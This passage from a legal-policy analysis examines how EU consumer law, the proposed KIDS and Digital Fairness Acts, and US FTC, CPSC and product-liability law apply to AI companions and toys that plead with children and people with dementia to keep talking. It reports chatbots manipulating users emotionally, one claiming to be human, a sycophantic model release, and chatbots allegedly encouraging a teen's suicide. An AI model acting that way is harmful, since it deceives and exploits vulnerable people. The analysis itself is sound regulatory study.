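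If nothing on the blacklist fits, the practice may still be misleading. A company misleads people if it deceives them about, for example, a product's nature or main characteristics, and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It can also mislead them by hiding a commercial purpose. The bear is not lonely, so its plea is false, but its maker might reply that a remark about feelings is not information about the product. That reply would not help a company whose chatbot claims to be a real woman, as Meta's Big sis Billie did to Thongbue Wongbandue. The nature of a chat service surely includes whether a person or a program is answering.

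The directive also forbids aggressive practices, which significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Orange Polska* (2019) that the pressure must in some way force the consumer's will. A company that controls a toy a child loves has some power over that child, but one sad sentence from the toy may be too mild to meet that test.

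An authority judging whether a practice is aggressive also considers whether the company knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This could help the woman's recently widowed daughter, who is not covered by the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability. She would have a reasonable case if she has told the app about her husband's death and it uses her grief to keep her talking.

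The general clause covers everything else. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from an honest company. Material distortion means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have made. The directive does not require intent. One of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited used no manipulative farewells, which makes it hard for its competitors to argue that a careful company can't avoid them.

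### Whose reaction counts

An authority normally considers how a practice would affect the average consumer, an imaginary person who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair this person's decisions. The average adult is still a poor standard for judging the bear, because a needy plea kept adults in the farewell experiment for only 26 more seconds.

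If a company directs a practice at a particular group, the authority considers the average member of that group instead, as it would under the AI Act. It would therefore judge the bear's plea by a young child's reaction. The law allows advertisers to make exaggerated claims that nobody is meant to take literally, and the maker could argue that the teddy bear's loneliness is such a claim. That argument is fair for the parent who buys the bear, but much weaker for a child who may believe the bear is lonely.

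The app's maker advertises to adults in general, so the woman has to rely on the directive's vulnerable-consumer standard. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable to it because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the company could have foreseen this. The authority then assesses the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group, even if the company never meant to reach them.

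Dementia is clearly an infirmity, but the company could point to the word "only", since its plea delays healthy adults too. Suppose the plea keeps most adults for half a minute and most people with moderate dementia for an hour. The authority could answer that half a minute is not a material distortion, so the plea materially distorts only the behaviour of people with dementia. The company's argument would be stronger if the plea kept everyone for an hour, but the plea would then probably be unfair to the average consumer as well.

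The company only had to foresee the effect on the group, even if it argues that it could not have known that this woman has dementia. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania, which suggests that a large company can know that vulnerable people use its product without identifying any of them.

### Whether staying to talk is a consumer decision

Unfairness under the directive depends on a transactional decision, meaning a decision about whether or how to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or use a contractual right. The six-year-old's decision to stay up may not qualify, because she buys nothing and her parents may have paid for the bear months ago.

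The Court of Justice reads the term "transactional decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), it held that the term covers decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering a shop. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive goes further and includes continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed. That reading makes good sense for a product that earns money from attention, but the guidance does not bind courts.

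According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), Article 3(3) of the proposed Act would make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Until that becomes law, an authority would be wise to look for a payment as well. If a woman renews her subscription each month because the app says it needs her, that renewal is a transactional decision on any reading. The case is harder for a toy bear that a family bought once, with no subscription.

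### Italy's action against Replika

The best-known European action against an AI companion came from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. In February 2023, it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. A companion app can't work without such data. The order took effect immediately under the General Data Protection Regulation, and the Garante cited risks to minors and emotionally fragile people.

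Luka advertised Replika as a virtual friend that could improve users' mood, calm their anxiety and help them find love. The Garante reasoned that a product that affects people's moods carries greater risks for those who are still growing up or emotionally fragile. It also found that children could receive replies entirely unsuitable for their age. Users opened an account by giving a name, an email address and a gender, and the app did not block users who said they were children. Luka could not rely on a contract with children to justify using their data, because children cannot make a valid contract of this kind under Italian law.

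In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, that its privacy policy was inadequate and that it had not checked users' ages, although Luka said minors could not use the app. The age checks Luka had since added were still flawed. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

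The Garante's reasons for acting included concern for emotionally fragile adults, but a company could fix the breaches it punished, with a clear privacy policy, a valid legal basis for using personal data and age checks for every user, and its app could still beg a lonely adult to stay. The case does show how quickly an authority can act when it does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. The Garante stopped Replika from using Italians' data with one urgent order, without having to establish that any user had become dependent.

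### The KIDS Act

European Parliament researchers Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted in May that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. The European Commission's proposal of 17 September 2026, the EU KIDS Act, would create one for children. "KIDS" stands for Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*).

The proposal defines two kinds of conversational product, AI companions and general conversational chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that both carry the same duties, so the distinction has little legal significance and a company would not lighten its duties by calling its product an assistant. Treating them alike seems sensible, since most people who use AI for company use a general chatbot. It is harder to tell which products fall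 outside both definitions, because Roeingh finds their boundaries difficult to predict. A bear with a chatbot inside looks like an AI companion, but its maker would probably contest that.

Article 14 sets the main duties for products that minors can use. The first is a ban on design features and system behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The ban applies even if the company didn't intend to create dependency and nobody can show that a particular child became dependent. Roeingh's example of ordinary use beginning to turn into reliance is a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves, which is almost exactly what the bear does.

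Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The provision is narrower than her statement and does not ban emotional engagement, so a chatbot could still comfort a teenager who has argued with his parents.

Companies would also have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small companies would be exempt from monitoring. That exemption could cover many toy makers and small companion apps, even though dependence is a harm that may appear only after release. A company that builds a chatbot into a social network, video service or game must not switch the chatbot on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

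Another rule prevents chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety requires it. Memory can make a companion chatbot seem more like a friend, for example when it asks about yesterday's quarrel. The Commission also worries that lasting memory leads to the collection of sensitive information and reinforces harmful patterns. The safety exception matters because a chatbot that can't use a child's earlier mention of suicidal thoughts may miss the danger the next day. But to tell when the exception applies, a company has to keep some record of what the child said.

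Limiting a toy's memory would do more to weaken a child's attachment to it than to stop it from asking the child to stay, since a toy can say "Please don't go yet" without any information about the child. When Murray and colleagues tested Miko 3, it remembered almost nothing between prompts but still sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

### Which ages the KIDS Act covers

*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes the proposal's strictest age limits, which apply to social networks and video-sharing services. Children under 13 generally could not have their own account, though they could use some video services for young children with access controlled by a guardian. At 13 and 14, they could have a limited account that a parent sets up and supervises. From 15, they could open an account themselves.

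These limits do not cover AI companions, although others had asked for restrictions on them. In October 2025, a European Parliament committee called for parental consent for anyone under 16 to use social media or AI companions, according to The Star's *EU lawmakers propose social media ban for under-16s* (2025). An expert report for the Commission recommended that children under 13 not use AI companions unsupervised, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). It also recommended requiring companies to prove that their services were safe for minors.

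Rules that depend on parents have a weakness, because parents may not know how much their children use AI. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey in which 40% of French children aged 11 and 12 said they used general AI tools at least weekly, while parents' answers gave a figure of 26%. Of the children that age who used such tools, 14% confided in them. Parents can't supervise conversations they don't know about, which is an argument for making the product itself safer.

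The safety duties would apply unless a company has used age assurance to establish that the user is over 18. The woman with dementia could therefore lose protection by proving her age. If minors can use her companion app and it has never checked her age, it would have to treat her like a child and could not plead with her. Once she has shown that she is 80, those duties would no longer apply to her.

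In Euronews' *The EU Kids Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that companies could have new duties even if they don't aim their products at children. These companies may find it cheaper to remove the pleas for everyone than to check ages and run two versions. The woman would then benefit too, although the law is meant for children.

The size of the fines for chatbots is less clear. IO+'s *Meta, OpenAI face crackdown under new EU Kids Act* (2026) gives a ceiling of 6% of revenue. But an AI system wrote that news item before the Commission presented the proposal, and the figure matches the existing ceiling for online platforms under the Digital Services Act. AI companions and chatbots would come under the AI Act's supervisory system, which has different penalties.

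### How to test whether a chatbot creates dependence

A company would have to decide before release whether its chatbot is likely to create emotional dependence. Roeingh describes a companion chatbot that remembers that a child was lonely, says it missed her, promises always to be there and invites her back whenever she feels misunderstood. Each message seems harmless alone, but over weeks she might learn to turn to the companion first.

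A long randomised trial could test whether children are more likely to become dependent on a companion that pleads than on one that simply says goodnight. If the rates were 7% and 5%, the trial would need about 2,200 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Half of the children would spend months with the design suspected of causing harm. A small toy company could not afford such a trial, and an ethics committee would probably refuse it.

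Testing the chatbot's behaviour is more practical. A company can run weeks of simulated conversation and count how often the chatbot pleads, claims to miss the user or discourages her from seeing friends. These tests don't require children to take part, and an authority could repeat them. But they measure what the chatbot does, not how a child responds, so someone must first decide which behaviours make dependence likely. The month-long trials with adults help little with this, and Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

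Roeingh also sees a gap in Article 14 because it does not expressly mention model training, which can make a chatbot agreeable and human-like. The gap may matter less than it seems, because a company has to remove a forbidden behaviour whether it came from a reward model, a novel in the training data or a system prompt. Proving that training caused the behaviour would also be much harder for an authority than proving that the behaviour occurred. But a rule on training could stop companies from rewarding long conversations before new forms of pressure emerge that no test covers.

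The companies would carry out the risk assessments themselves. In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute supports putting AI companions and general chatbots under the same rules but asks for clearer definitions and independent verification. OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o after its own checks had gone well, which is a good reason to want an outside check.

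### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, on 11 November 2026. The proposal would repeal the 2005 directive and move most of its rules into a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that the main reason for the change is enforcement, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. For cross-border cases that national authorities handle together, the maximum fine would still be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

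The proposal rewords the test for vulnerable consumers in Article 5(3). It replaces "mental or physical infirmity" with "disability", keeps age and credulity, and adds a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The directive already uses the last phrase in its test for aggressive practices. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances, not only from belonging to a group such as older or disabled people.

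The widowed daughter would benefit most. Bereavement is plainly a misfortune, so an authority could judge the plea by its effect on a recently bereaved person. Someone in a short psychotic episode might also qualify, even if it is too brief to count as a disability. But the words "of such gravity" exclude many circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, names exhaustion and loneliness among the states that can change how people respond to commercial pressure. A man who is tired and alone on a Sunday night may find a plea hard to refuse, but he would probably not meet the test.

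Article 10 would prohibit companies from designing or running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a companion app where each user talks privately to a chatbot.

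The new law may also cover the bear. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. If the new law uses the same definition, the software that produces the bear's replies could count as an online interface, even though the bear has no screen. A court might still hesitate to apply the term to a stuffed animal.

A new blacklist of ten deceptive designs would accompany Article 10. Domínguez de Olazábal explains that it includes fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Saying goodnight is a decision to leave, so a chatbot that pleads with a user to stay after each of three goodbyes seems to be trying repeatedly to reverse it. It is less clear whether one plea a night would count. The Commission could add practices to the list without a new law, so it could name pleas from chatbots once it had evidence about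 them. A breach of these digital rules would automatically count as unfair, so the authority would not also have to apply the general clause.

### What a company has to know about its users

Two other articles in the Digital Fairness Act depend on what a company knows about the consumer. Article 12 would prohibit a company from advertising based on profiling when it knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. Article 13 would prohibit a company from personalising prices based on profiling "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm" when it knows with the same certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

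Suppose the company behind the companion app sees that the woman returns every night, and raises the price of her subscription from €10 to €25 a month because she seems unlikely to cancel. The company would break Article 13 only if it knew with reasonable certainty that she was vulnerable, and Articles 12 and 13 do not require companies to collect more data to find out. It would have little excuse if she had told the app that she has dementia, but if she only repeats herself and sleeps badly, it could probably say that it did not know.

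This threshold gives the company a reason not to learn about the woman's health, but a duty to find out would mean monitoring every user. A ban on using signs of compulsive use to set prices would avoid both problems, because it would apply whatever the company knew about her health. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain one.

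Article 10 has no such threshold. An authority could act against a plea likely to manipulate users even if the company knew nothing about the woman except that she had said goodnight.

### Off switches for addictive design

The proposed KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act would put the term "addictive design" into the operative text of EU legislation for the first time, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Article 9 of the KIDS Act would prohibit social networks and video services from encouraging compulsive or excessive use by minors. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers users of all ages and recognises that features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use.

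Mostly, though, Article 17 would only require companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies have tested on them. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted consumers to choose whether to turn these features on. Respondents were not a random sample, so the figure is weak evidence of what most Europeans want.

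The Commission's concern about consumer experience is reasonable for autoplay, which many viewers like, but much weaker for chatbots' pleas to stay. Few people would complain if a companion app let them leave without pleading, and those who enjoy the pleas could turn them on.

An off switch helps people who can foresee that they will regret staying, but the users who most need it are the least likely to use it. A six-year-old will not open a settings menu, and her parents may not know that the bear pleads with her to stay. The woman with dementia may not find the switch or may forget it exists. Her daughter could use it for her, but many people with dementia have no relative who looks after their phone.

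The bear's plea would be illegal under Article 10 if it counts as a manipulative interface, but legal under Article 17 if it counts as an addictive feature that users can turn off. Domínguez de Olazábal asks for the law to make clear that an off switch is no defence to manipulation. The plea puts the same pressure on the child whether or not her parents could have disabled it.

| Rule | What an authority would have to show | The bear and the child | The app and the woman |
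|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 directive (in force) | The plea is unfair and likely to change a transactional decision | A good case if staying to play counts as a decision | A good case if the effect on people with dementia was foreseeable |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | The design is likely to create emotional dependence in minors | A strong case if the chatbot in the toy meets a definition | Protected only if minors can use the app and it has not established that she is an adult |
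| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | The interface is likely to deceive or manipulate | A good case if the bear's software is an online interface | A good case |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | The feature is addictive and users can't turn it off | Depends on a parent using the switch | Depends on her or her daughter using it |

### Overlapping laws and who objects

A chatbot's plea to a teenager might breach the AI Act, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act at once, and different authorities could investigate it. Existing bodies would enforce the KIDS Act, and its Article 34(7) directs them to coordinate. Galissaire sees an advantage in not creating new institutions but thinks this makes coordination more important.

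The 2005 directive already forbids many of the designs that the proposed Digital Fairness Act would name. Before the proposal appeared, some sceptics warned that it would duplicate existing rules, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). But a general ban that authorities must argue case by case has not worked well. BEUC cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. A ban on a named practice is also easier for companies to follow than a broad standard of fairness.

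Consumer and digital rights groups mostly want the law to be stricter. BEUC supports the proposal and has urged Parliament and governments to back its aims. Other critics told The Brussels Times that the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros" (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). Before the proposal came out, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, had traced manipulative and addictive designs to business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, companies will keep looking for pressure tactics that the blacklist doesn't mention. Article 29 of the proposal would partly address this by forbidding conduct that undermines the digital rules.

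Companies would have twelve months to comply once the Digital Fairness Act enters into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls that short for a law that requires new interfaces across the consumer internet. Complying would be easier for a toy maker that mainly has to stop its bear from pleading. Goodwin expected in 2025 that the law could enter into force by late 2027, so companies might have to comply from late 2028. Until then, consumer authorities acting against the bear or the app have to use the 2005 directive.

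## United States: deception, unfairness and defective design

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's ban on AI that exploits age or disability, so regulators and families rely on consumer protection and product liability law. Consumer protection law fits the bear and the companion app better, because a regulator can act before anyone is seriously hurt. Product liability has produced the better-known cases, most of them about suicides or delusions. The leading case settled, and the largest group of cases was still in pretrial proceedings in autumn 2026, so courts have decided very little about what chatbot makers owe vulnerable users.

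### When a practice is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company's claim, practice or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect which product they choose or how they behave towards it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

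If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or older people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. It would therefore judge the bear's plea by the reaction of a young child, who may well believe that the bear is lonely. The test for whether a claim is material covers conduct as well as purchases. A child who keeps playing because she pities the bear has changed how she uses the product, so the plea can be material even though she buys nothing.

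The FTC might have an easier case over what the maker tells parents. Two senators told the FTC in a letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) that companies advertise AI toys as tutors and as "a safe, gentle friend", largely without evidence. Advertisers need a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. "Gentle friend" is vague, but a company would struggle to defend it if the toy makes children feel guilty at bedtime.

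The woman with dementia has a weaker case. Her app's maker sells to adults in general, so the FTC would normally ask whether the app would mislead an ordinary adult, who knows that software doesn't get lonely. Unlike EU consumer law, the FTC's deception test gives special weight to a group only if the company targeted it. Her case would be stronger if the maker had advertised the app as company for older people. It would also be stronger if the app had claimed to be human, as Meta's chatbot did to Thongbue Wongbandue, because that could mislead many healthy adults too.

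A company can also deceive people by leaving out information. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy under which AI developers would probably break the law if they steered a model's answers towards objectives that users do not expect. The proposal is about accuracy, but its reasoning might also cover a companion app that secretly selects replies to prolong conversations. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC did not identify a single deceived consumer. The FTC says developers could avoid liability through clear disclosure, but this would do little to protect users who forget the notice within hours.

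### When a practice is unfair

A practice can be unfair without involving a falsehood. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994. The test could cover a plea such as "Stay a little longer", which is neither true nor false.

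Substantial injury would probably be the hardest part to prove. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said substantial injury usually means financial loss or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional effects alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. But a small harm to many people can be enough. If 100,000 bears each keep a child up for twenty minutes a night, the children lose about 33,000 hours of sleep every night. The woman's loss of two hours a night is a more obvious injury, and the case would be stronger if she also kept paying for a subscription because the app said it needed her.

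Most adults can avoid the injury by closing the app. The woman may not be able to, and the 1980 statement mentions undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers", such as cancer patients who buy fraudulent cures. For the child, the FTC would probably consider what her parents could have done. In 2016, a federal court ruled for the FTC against Amazon, which had billed parents for in-app purchases that their children made without permission. Amazon argued that parents could have avoided the charges, but the court disagreed because many did not know such charges were possible. Parents who don't know that the bear pleads with their child are in a similar position until they find out.

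The relevant benefits are those of the plea, not of the whole product. The woman may enjoy talking to the app, but she could still do so if it ended with an ordinary goodnight. Adults who like the pleas could still turn them on, and at least one companion app, Flourish, already doesn't use them.

A similar case was brought in 2024 against NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that the company sent users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from people they knew, including one about a secret crush, and then sold subscriptions by falsely promising to reveal the sender. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and stop offering the app to under-18s, but the settlement did not establish that the allegations were true. The case also differs from that of the bear, which asks users for their time but not for money.

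Even if the FTC won a case against the bear's maker, it usually could not fine the company for a first breach of Section 5. It could obtain an order to stop the pleas, then seek fines if the company disobeyed.

### What the FTC has done about chatbots and toys

In September 2025, the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and enforce age limits. The answers could show whether a company rewards its chatbot for prolonging conversations.

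The orders were part of a study, not an enforcement action, and no report or case appears to have come from it so far. The study concentrates on children and teenagers, and none of the seven companies is mainly a toy maker. In February 2026, the leaders of the Senate's committee on ageing wrote to the FTC about the risks to older adults and people with disabilities (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026). The senators who wrote about AI toys the following month asked the FTC to seek a court order against deceptive or unfair marketing.

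The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation to CBS News on 30 September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The agency has since demanded information about safety incidents, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It has not said publicly whether it is looking at emotional dependence.

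The Federal Trade Commission's cases against makers of connected toys have been about data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information. In 2018, the toy maker VTech paid $650,000 to settle charges that it had collected children's data without proper consent and had failed to protect it. In September 2025, the robot toy maker Apitor settled claims that its app let a Chinese company collect children's locations without their parents' consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty but did not have to pay it because it lacked the money.

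The FTC updated its COPPA rule in 2025. According to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI 'Companion' Makers on Kids' Safety*, companies now need a parent's opt-in consent for targeted advertising and face tighter limits on keeping and sharing children's data. These rules could make it harder to build a reward model from children's conversations. But COPPA does not prohibit the bear from pleading with a child if the parents agree to the recordings and the company handles them properly.

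### Why the toy safety regulator excludes psychological harm

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can recall dangerous toys, but its acting chairman, Feldman, says it has no power over psychological harm. In *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair* (2026), he told toy makers that the agency's duty to prevent unreasonable risks of injury had always applied to physical injury. He said the agency was "not a content regulator" and lacked both the expertise and the authority to assess mental or emotional harm. He added that extending its powers would risk exceeding the limits Congress had set. According to Crowell's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026), he had given three senators the same answer a few days earlier.

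The wording of the Consumer Product Safety Act supports an argument against Feldman's view. The Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, and does not say that the illness must be physical. A toy that caused depression might therefore pose a risk of injury under the Act. But going to bed twenty minutes late is not an illness, so even this broader reading would probably not cover the bear's plea.

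Feldman also excludes physical harm that a toy's "physical characteristics or operation" did not directly cause. If a toy bear tells a child where to find matches and she burns herself, the maker could argue that the match caused the injury and the bear only supplied information. The CPSC could answer that talking is how the toy operates, but Feldman does not say whether he would accept that argument.

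Feldman also said that the agency had found no evidence that AI in toys had injured children. This is less reassuring about emotional harm, because the agency's main injury surveillance system collects reports from hospital emergency departments, and few parents would take a child there for distress at being separated from a toy. He reasonably argues that an agency experienced in choking hazards is poorly placed to judge conversations. If he is right about the agency's powers, only Congress can fill the gap in federal safety regulation, though some states have begun to regulate AI toys.

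### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict liability, someone injured by a defective product can often sue its maker without proving that the maker was careless. American courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical goods, not to services or ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide. The court treated the book as a product but not the information in it. It added that software that fails to work as designed might be different.

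A teddy bear is clearly a product, but its maker could argue that the bear's words are more like the text of the mushroom guide. A companion app runs on the customer's own phone and has no physical part of its own. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent case to address this problem for a chatbot.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into sexualised conversations and emotional dependence, and had urged him in their last exchange to come home to it. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. It pointed out that courts had rejected suits blaming suicides on songs and role-playing games.

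In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. At that stage, she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as a lack of age checks, and not from ideas expressed in it. She also allowed Garcia's claim under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair practices to continue.

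This distinction works well for age checks but is hard to apply when a chatbot pleads with a user to stay. "Please don't go yet" is expression, but it may also result from a design that rewards long conversations. A claim based on the sentence itself would probably face a strong speech defence. A plaintiff would have a better claim if they challenged the reward, but they would need the company's training records to show that it produced the sentence.

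### Free speech as a defence

Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not ready to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The ruling was provisional, and other judges may disagree.

Techdirt discusses two Supreme Court decisions that support the companies. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court held that video games receive full First Amendment protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social network's choices about which posts to present as protected editorial judgement. A chatbot maker can argue that deciding how its characters talk is much like writing a game or editing a feed.

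But in *Moody*, the Court expressly left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". A reward model that predicts whether the user will keep talking seems closer to such a feed than to an editor, because nobody at the company chose to have the bear express loneliness. A written persona has a better claim to protection, though it would be odd if companies gained that protection simply by writing manipulative lines themselves.

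The strength of a speech defence would also depend on the remedy. An order to check ages or remove a reward for longer conversations targets conduct more than expression. An order barring a fictional character from begging users to stay restricts what the character can say, so a court would probably examine it more closely, especially if it covered adults.

### How Garcia ended

No appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's ruling. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that four other cases also settled. The ruling remains useful to other plaintiffs but does not bind other courts, and Garcia never had to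 prove at trial that the chatbot caused the boy's death.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and plans to sell its business or close the platform. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company also faced much larger competitors, so the lawsuits may only partly explain the bankruptcy.

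Forty state attorneys general have asked the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy to protect users in any sale. The company holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, says a buyer could reverse the restrictions on minors because the company adopted them voluntarily. A buyer could also acquire records of what kept vulnerable people talking.

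### Defects, warnings and the cause of a suicide

A plaintiff who establishes that a chatbot is a product must still prove that it was defective and caused an injury. California courts consider a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A safer alternative design is important evidence. For the bear, that could be a version that says goodnight.

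A company can also be liable for failing to warn users about a risk it knew or should have known about. The bear's maker could warn parents on the box, but the woman with dementia may forget or misunderstand a warning inside her app. Companies sometimes use warnings as a defence, but that defence would be weak if the warning was aimed at someone who couldn't act on it.

Neither the child nor the woman has much reason to sue, because damages for lost sleep would be small and the loss would be expensive to prove. If the woman fell while tired after a late night, her family might have a claim worth bringing. Product liability is therefore better at addressing rare, serious harm than pleas that make many people lose a little sleep.

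Causation is particularly hard to prove in suicide cases because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a separate act that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the death. They make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person or caused a mental state in which the person couldn't control the impulse. Some courts also consider whether the suicide was foreseeable. A company that knows a user has described suicidal plans will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the death.

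Statistics about users in general may not be enough to prove that a chatbot's design caused a particular death. Suppose a design raises the risk of suicide by half, so that three users die for every two who would have died without it. If the design only adds deaths, the chance that it caused any particular one is (1.5 − 1)/1.5, or one in three. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that causation is more likely than not, so these figures alone would not be enough, even though the design kills people. Chat logs can provide the missing evidence by showing what the chatbot said to this user and how he responded.

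### Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. They also note that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material, and allege that it chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

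OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its formal answer in November 2025, it said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, including by getting around its safety measures. The terms also required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. The defence based on these terms may be less persuasive when the user is a distressed teenager, since a company can foresee that such users will ignore them.

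In February 2026, a judge ordered that *Raine* and eleven other cases be handled together (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, and Adam's father opposed it. The order paused the cases until a new judge took over. Coordination saves the parties from repeating the same work, but it doesn't decide whether any of the claims is right.

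The lawyers who asked for coordination say ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, flattery, constant availability and insistence on continuing conversations together encouraged psychological dependence. A useful assistant could have several of these features, so the plaintiffs will probably need to show that safer versions were possible and would have prevented the harm. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, which gives them some evidence that it could change the model's manner quickly.

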